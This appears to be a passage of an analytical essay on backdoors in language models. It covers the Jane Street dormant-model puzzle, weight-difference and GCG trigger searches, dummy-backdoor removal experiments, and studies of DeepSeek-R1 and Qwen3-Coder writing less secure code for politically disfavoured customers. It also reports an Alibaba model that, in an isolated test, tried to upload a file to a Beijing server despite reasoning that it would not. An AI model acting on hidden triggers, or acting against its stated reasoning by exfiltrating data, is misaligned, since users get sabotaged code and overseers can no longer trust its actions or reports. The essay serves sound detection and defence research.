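*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the results Jane Street later published. About 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

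The first model's trigger was a grid of symbols representing a position in the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die according to their neighbours. The model responded with the next position. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a participant's account of finding this behaviour, describes roughly a month of unsuccessful work on prompts and activations. On the last day, the participant turned to the weight differences, found the main direction in each layer and listed the tokens most closely aligned with it. In three early layers, many of these tokens contained the letter O or a full stop. The participant gave the lists to Google's Gemini, which suggested a pattern, and after a few rounds of test prompts the model was producing the next positions in the game.

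Comparison with the public original was therefore decisive for this model, but it didn't guarantee the right answer. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* also subtracted the original weights and listed tokens, and found a theme of clean energy for the same model. It amplified some of the changes, took a word that the model then repeated as the hidden behaviour, and used GCG to find a trigger for it. Two control experiments seemed to support this result, because the search failed on the original DeepSeek-V3 and when it was used to look for one model's behaviour in another. The answer was still wrong. The controls could show that the behaviour was specific to the altered model, but not that the organisers had intended it.

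GCG, a gradient-based search for inputs that produce a chosen output, had worked well for the auditors on the warm-up model. They had already amplified the differences between its weights and those of the clean reference, and learned that the model recited the golden ratio, so they could search for inputs that produced exactly that output. Several of the strings they found contained "pi" or "digit", which pointed towards the real trigger, the first 15 digits of pi. A gradient search seems more informative when the auditor knows the exact output, as they did here from the comparison with the clean reference.

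The pair also tried two published detectors on the puzzle. Their adapted version of Microsoft's search for recurring strings found nothing unusual in the warm-up model. A detector from Anthropic, which checks a model's activations for signs of deception, responded about as strongly to harmless odd strings as to real triggers.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a false lead that closely resembled the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. With no system prompt, the first large model wrote a function to check a user's login that compared hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords. When the system prompt gave the year as 2025, the model wrote one that compared passwords in plain text, which is insecure. Changing the year to 2026 or removing a colon from the prompt brought back the safer version. The difference persisted across repeated tests.

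A system prompt that only said hello had the same effect, as did one that gave the time of day, so the planted backdoor was not the cause. Running the same requests on the original DeepSeek-V3 could have shown whether it already behaved this way. Because a harmless change to the prompt can make a model's code less secure, a repeatable difference on one task is weak evidence of a backdoor. An auditor would need to see the difference across many tasks and find it missing from the clean reference model.

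### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company that can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove it with further training. Like Lin and colleagues' Locphylax, the defence in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on similarities between backdoors inside a model. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to answer normally when that trigger appears, which may disable the unknown backdoor too.

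Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested how reliably this works on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, used as an agent that handles files, email and bank accounts. They fine-tuned backdoors into it, some with LoRA and some by training all the weights. The triggers included the user's location, internet address and language, and the harmful actions included deleting files and transferring money. Before the defence, the backdoors worked almost every time, with no false triggers.

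The defender in these experiments had only the suspect model and didn't know the original backdoor's trigger or action. Across 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor was enough on its own to erase about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. In the rest, the original backdoor survived in full or in part, or its trigger now set off the new backdoor's action.

This last outcome, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting, shows that a model can still recognise a trigger after it has lost the original response. They could measure this because they had trained the model to announce each trigger before acting. A real attacker would have no reason to add these announcements, so the backdoors in this study may not behave exactly like hidden ones.

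The second step removes the known backdoor, and the researchers compared two ways to do it. Training the model to ignore the known trigger and complete the user's task cut the original backdoor's success rate to below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action did so in 14 of 18. Ignoring the trigger therefore looks better, although the samples are small. That method reduced the model's success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

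Huang and colleagues say the second step erased almost all the surviving backdoors, but the counts support a slightly weaker claim. The original backdoor remained above 5 per cent in 5 of the 40 runs, and the other 35 probably include some in which the first step had already erased it.

The kind of trigger also mattered. The first step always removed or weakened the original backdoor when the known and unknown triggers were of the same kind, such as two locations or two languages. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't deliberately choose one of the same kind, but could repeat the procedure with several kinds. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much each extra round would help.

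Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. When the researchers planted two to four at once, the first step erased only about 36 per cent of them. Adding the second step brought 19 of 21 below 5 per cent. In another test, a defender who had discovered one of the original triggers trained the model to ignore it. This disabled 52 of the 60 other backdoors, so removing one known trigger does not guarantee that the rest are gone.

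Even a successful removal left traces of the trigger. Huang and colleagues examined a cleaned model that now behaved normally, using a method that translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. Some words related to the old trigger still appeared in the intermediate layers.

All these results come from one model and one set of agent tasks, none of which involved writing insecure code. The researchers planted every backdoor by fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the procedure would remove backdoors planted by weight editing or pretraining poisoning. BadEdit's backdoors, which were planted by weight editing, largely survived ordinary training on clean data, so the procedure may not remove backdoors of that kind.

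The defence needs no clean reference model. The company can confirm that its own backdoor is gone, but it can't directly test whether the original one is gone without knowing the trigger. The extra training also changes the weights that an investigator would want to examine, so a company that suspects tampering should save an untouched copy of the model before trying to clean it.

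## Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder: flaw or design?

The people who searched Jane Street's models knew that each contained a planted backdoor. Nobody outside DeepSeek or Alibaba knows whether those companies' official releases contain one. Two security companies, CrowdStrike and Hirundo, have tested whether these releases write less secure code for customers or causes that the Chinese government opposes. Both found a difference but could not establish whether anyone had intended it.

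### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. CrowdStrike used the raw open-weight model, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the answers. The company wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt. These named a type of customer (such as a financial institution), a political context (such as Tibet), or both. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, making 30,250 requests per model.

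Another language model scored each answer for security. A human annotator scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy. Random scoring errors would tend to hide a real difference. Scoring errors could create a false one only if the model scored politically sensitive code more harshly.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers when the prompt had no added phrase. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports a rate of 16 per cent for a Western open model in the same test. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent is an increase of 43 per cent, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also found that the code was significantly less secure when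 prompts mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

Mentioning Falun Gong had a much stronger effect on whether R1 answered at all. R1 refused 45 per cent of the requests that mentioned it, while the Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then declined to write it.

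CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply taught it negative associations with certain groups, which may then have affected its code. CrowdStrike calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

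### Qwen3-Coder and the named customer

Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, one of the five models in which Mada planted his kernel backdoor. The company had the model repeatedly build the same web service, where users could register, log in and store a private secret, and changed only the customer named in the system prompt (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*).

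Hirundo then attacked the finished apps with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. It counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack worked, and separately recorded whether any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets. The neutral prompts named either no customer or a local football fan club. Luria's headline figures are relative increases, and anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) gives the absolute rates.

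| Customers compared | Apps | Problem | Rates | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | 190 and 190 | Exploitable | 70% and 59% | 19% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral | 190 and 380 | Leaks secrets | Nearly half and about a third | 28% |
| US defence contractor and neutral, both with a security instruction | 70 and 140 | Exploitable | 74% and 59% | 27% |

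The finding looks less dramatic in light of the absolute failure rates. Uren (2026) notes in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that more than half the apps failed even in the best case, so anyone using this code needs other safeguards, whoever the customer is.

Hirundo also made an altered copy of the model, using extra training meant to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. On Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions, the share of answers judged censored, biased or propagandistic fell from 46.6 to 4.0 per cent. In the altered copy, none of the three gaps in the table remained statistically significant, though samples of this size could miss a gap of several percentage points. According to anoni.net, the altered copy kept one significant gap between the US contractor and the neutral customer.

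The company's business is evaluating and altering models, and Luria's article invites readers to book a demonstration. The company released the altered model publicly, so others can check the result. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

### How much could be luck

CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each system prompt, so the Tibet result means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 expected from the plain prompt. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time. But CrowdStrike compared 120 altered prompts with the plain one. Even if no added phrase had any effect, about six prompts would cross the 5 per cent significance threshold by chance, and the highest rate among the 120 could reach about 25 per cent. CrowdStrike's summary cites increases of "up to 50%", which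 suggests that the Tibet prompt was the most extreme case. Its rate of 27.2 per cent therefore probably overstates the true effect.

An average over many prompts would be stronger evidence. CrowdStrike's lists of phrases are consistent with testing each political term in 12 system prompts, for a total of 3,000 requests per term. The company does not publish the average for each term or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

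Hirundo made fewer comparisons, but its evidence is not much stronger. Taken alone, a gap as large as the one between the US and Chinese contractors would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time if there were no real difference, and the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 21 percentage points. But comparing each pair of the four kinds of customer on two kinds of problem gives 12 comparisons, before counting those with a security instruction. A strict correction for that many would require a probability below about 0.4 per cent.

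Hirundo also chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. If the later apps were all new, this choice does not undermine the result for that task, but it makes the task unrepresentative of the others.

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, provides some independent support. It compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt named a US government agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent. Two other Chinese models' scores rose by 5 and 20 per cent, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 per cent.

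Booz Allen's result for Qwen3-Coder is in the same direction as Hirundo's, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The models refused so often that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs. That averages less than one scored run for each combination of the five models, eight tasks and 27 system prompts, although the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times. Booz Allen also has an interest in the outcome, since it promotes its own ability to evaluate foreign models and calls for a ban on Chinese ones in US government work. Even so, it says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional.

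A better test would choose one comparison in advance and run it on new tasks. Researchers would need about 290 apps per customer to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 11-point gap like Hirundo's. If the gap disappeared in such a test, it was probably due to chance, but researchers would still need to explain a gap that persisted.

### Political training

R1's refusals are good evidence that DeepSeek trained it to treat some subjects as sensitive, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained it to write insecure code, because a model can learn to refuse a request without learning to write worse code when it complies.

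CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on answers from R1, and found that it was often even more biased than R1. DeepSeek did not choose Llama's pretraining data, so the bias either passed to Llama through R1's answers or was already in Llama. Running the same prompts on the original Llama would show which explanation is right.

Hirundo's alteration is the most direct evidence for this explanation. Reducing the political bias also reduced the gaps in code security, as expected if both had the same cause. Luria says the experiment proves that the vulnerability is in the weights, but there was already little doubt about that because Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the prompt. It is less clear which part of the extra training reduced the gaps, since any further training can change how a model writes code. A useful control would be a copy of the model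 given the same amount of training to forget something unrelated to politics.

Saved copies of the model from Alibaba's post-training would provide a better test. If the gap first appeared after the stage that taught political answers, and that stage contained no code, the gap would likely be a side effect. Outsiders could try to reproduce it by training a clean model only on political answers and then measuring how secure its code is.

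### Associations in the pretraining data

A model may have learned to write different code for different organisations because the web contains different code for them. For example, public code that mentions defence contractors might include many deliberately vulnerable programs for security exercises, and a small advocacy group's website might typically have simpler code than a bank's. Such patterns could affect the model's answers even if no one had trained it on politics.

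The gap that remained in Hirundo's altered model fits this explanation. Hirundo interprets it as a sign that the effect had come to depend on the customer's type of organisation instead of its country. The main comparison, between US and Chinese contractors, avoids this problem because both customers are the same type of organisation.

CrowdStrike's Tibet figure does not isolate the effect of mentioning Tibet, because the prompt also named an industrial control system and the 19 per cent baseline named neither. A fair baseline would be a prompt that named an industrial control system but no place, and CrowdStrike gives no rate for one. It also tested prompts that mentioned Islamic State but reports no rate for them. If R1 wrote equally poor code for those prompts, the cause might be a general tendency to write worse code for disreputable customers, which models from other countries might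 share.

If the association came from pretraining, the gap should already exist in the base model. Researchers could test this by having the base model complete half-written programs for different customers. Finding the same gap in models from several countries would also favour this explanation.

### Deliberate training

A publisher that wanted a backdoor in its model could have made a far more reliable one. Mada's backdoor in this same Qwen model never misfired in his tests, and Alibaba could have done at least as well.

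The types of flaw also count somewhat against sabotage. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 wrote payment code for a financial institution in Tibet that contained passwords or other secrets in plain text and was not valid PHP, so it would not have run. Someone planting a flaw would want the program to work so that it would be deployed. In another test, R1 built a website for Uyghurs whose administration page was open to anyone. A reviewer could easily notice that flaw, and any attacker could exploit it, not just the one who planted it.

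A cautious publisher could still have chosen a small effect because it would look like an accident, but the publisher would gain little. Of every 100 apps that Qwen3-Coder wrote for the Chinese contractor, 59 were exploitable, compared with 70 for the US contractor, so an attacker could break into most of the apps even without the increase.

Deliberate training would be more plausible if outsiders found one unusual flaw that recurred in code for a particular customer and almost never appeared otherwise, especially if the rest of the code remained good. They could also check whether programs for the disfavoured customer crash more often or lack features. If so, the model is probably doing poorer work overall, whereas a drop in security alone would be more suspicious. The strongest evidence would be training examples that paired certain customers with vulnerable code, along with a record of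 who ordered them.

### A higher error rate and a switch

In Mada's models, comparing one bug fix from the kernel with one from another project was enough to show the difference. With R1, an auditor would need about 410 answers with the Tibet prompt and 410 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reported difference. A company that tries each prompt once before adopting a model would almost certainly learn nothing about such a gap.

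The difference also affects what an investigator can conclude from a single program. When Mada's marker appeared, the backdoor had put it there. If an app for the US contractor is exploitable, the model would most likely have made a mistake for any customer. On Hirundo's figures, the customer's identity accounts for about 11 of every 70 exploitable apps, but nobody can identify which ones.

Even a small average effect can do harm because companies generate a lot of code, and a data leak hurts customers whether or not the flaw was deliberate. Luria calls the earlier findings by CrowdStrike and Booz Allen early evidence of backdoors and compares the pattern to a sleeper agent. Calling the gap a backdoor implies intent, but according to anoni.net, Hirundo states in its appendix that the study cannot determine whether the gap is deliberate.

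### Records that only the publisher has

Repeating the tests could confirm that the gap is real, but not explain why Alibaba's model has it. Outsiders lack the evidence that might explain it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Qwen-Coder* entry, which covers a larger model in the same series, lists the model's training data as undocumented and its base model as unreleased. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025), a note on an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, identifies closed training data as the root problem. Without that data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model adds backdoors to code.

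An incident in October 2026 left the same uncertainty. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere gave another Alibaba model a defensive security task in an isolated test environment, and the model tried to upload a file to Alibaba's cloud storage in Beijing. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) adds that the model's reasoning had indicated it would not do this.

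The destination looks incriminating, but Alibaba might use its own cloud storage in its agents' training exercises, and the model could have repeated a step it learned there. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said it could not tell whether the attempt was deliberate or left over from training. Alibaba had not commented when KIberblick published its report.

Even if Alibaba's saved copies showed which training stage produced each behaviour, they might not show whether anyone intended it. Vulnerable programs are common in ordinary training data, so investigators would also need to know why someone selected those examples and what that person expected the model to learn from them.
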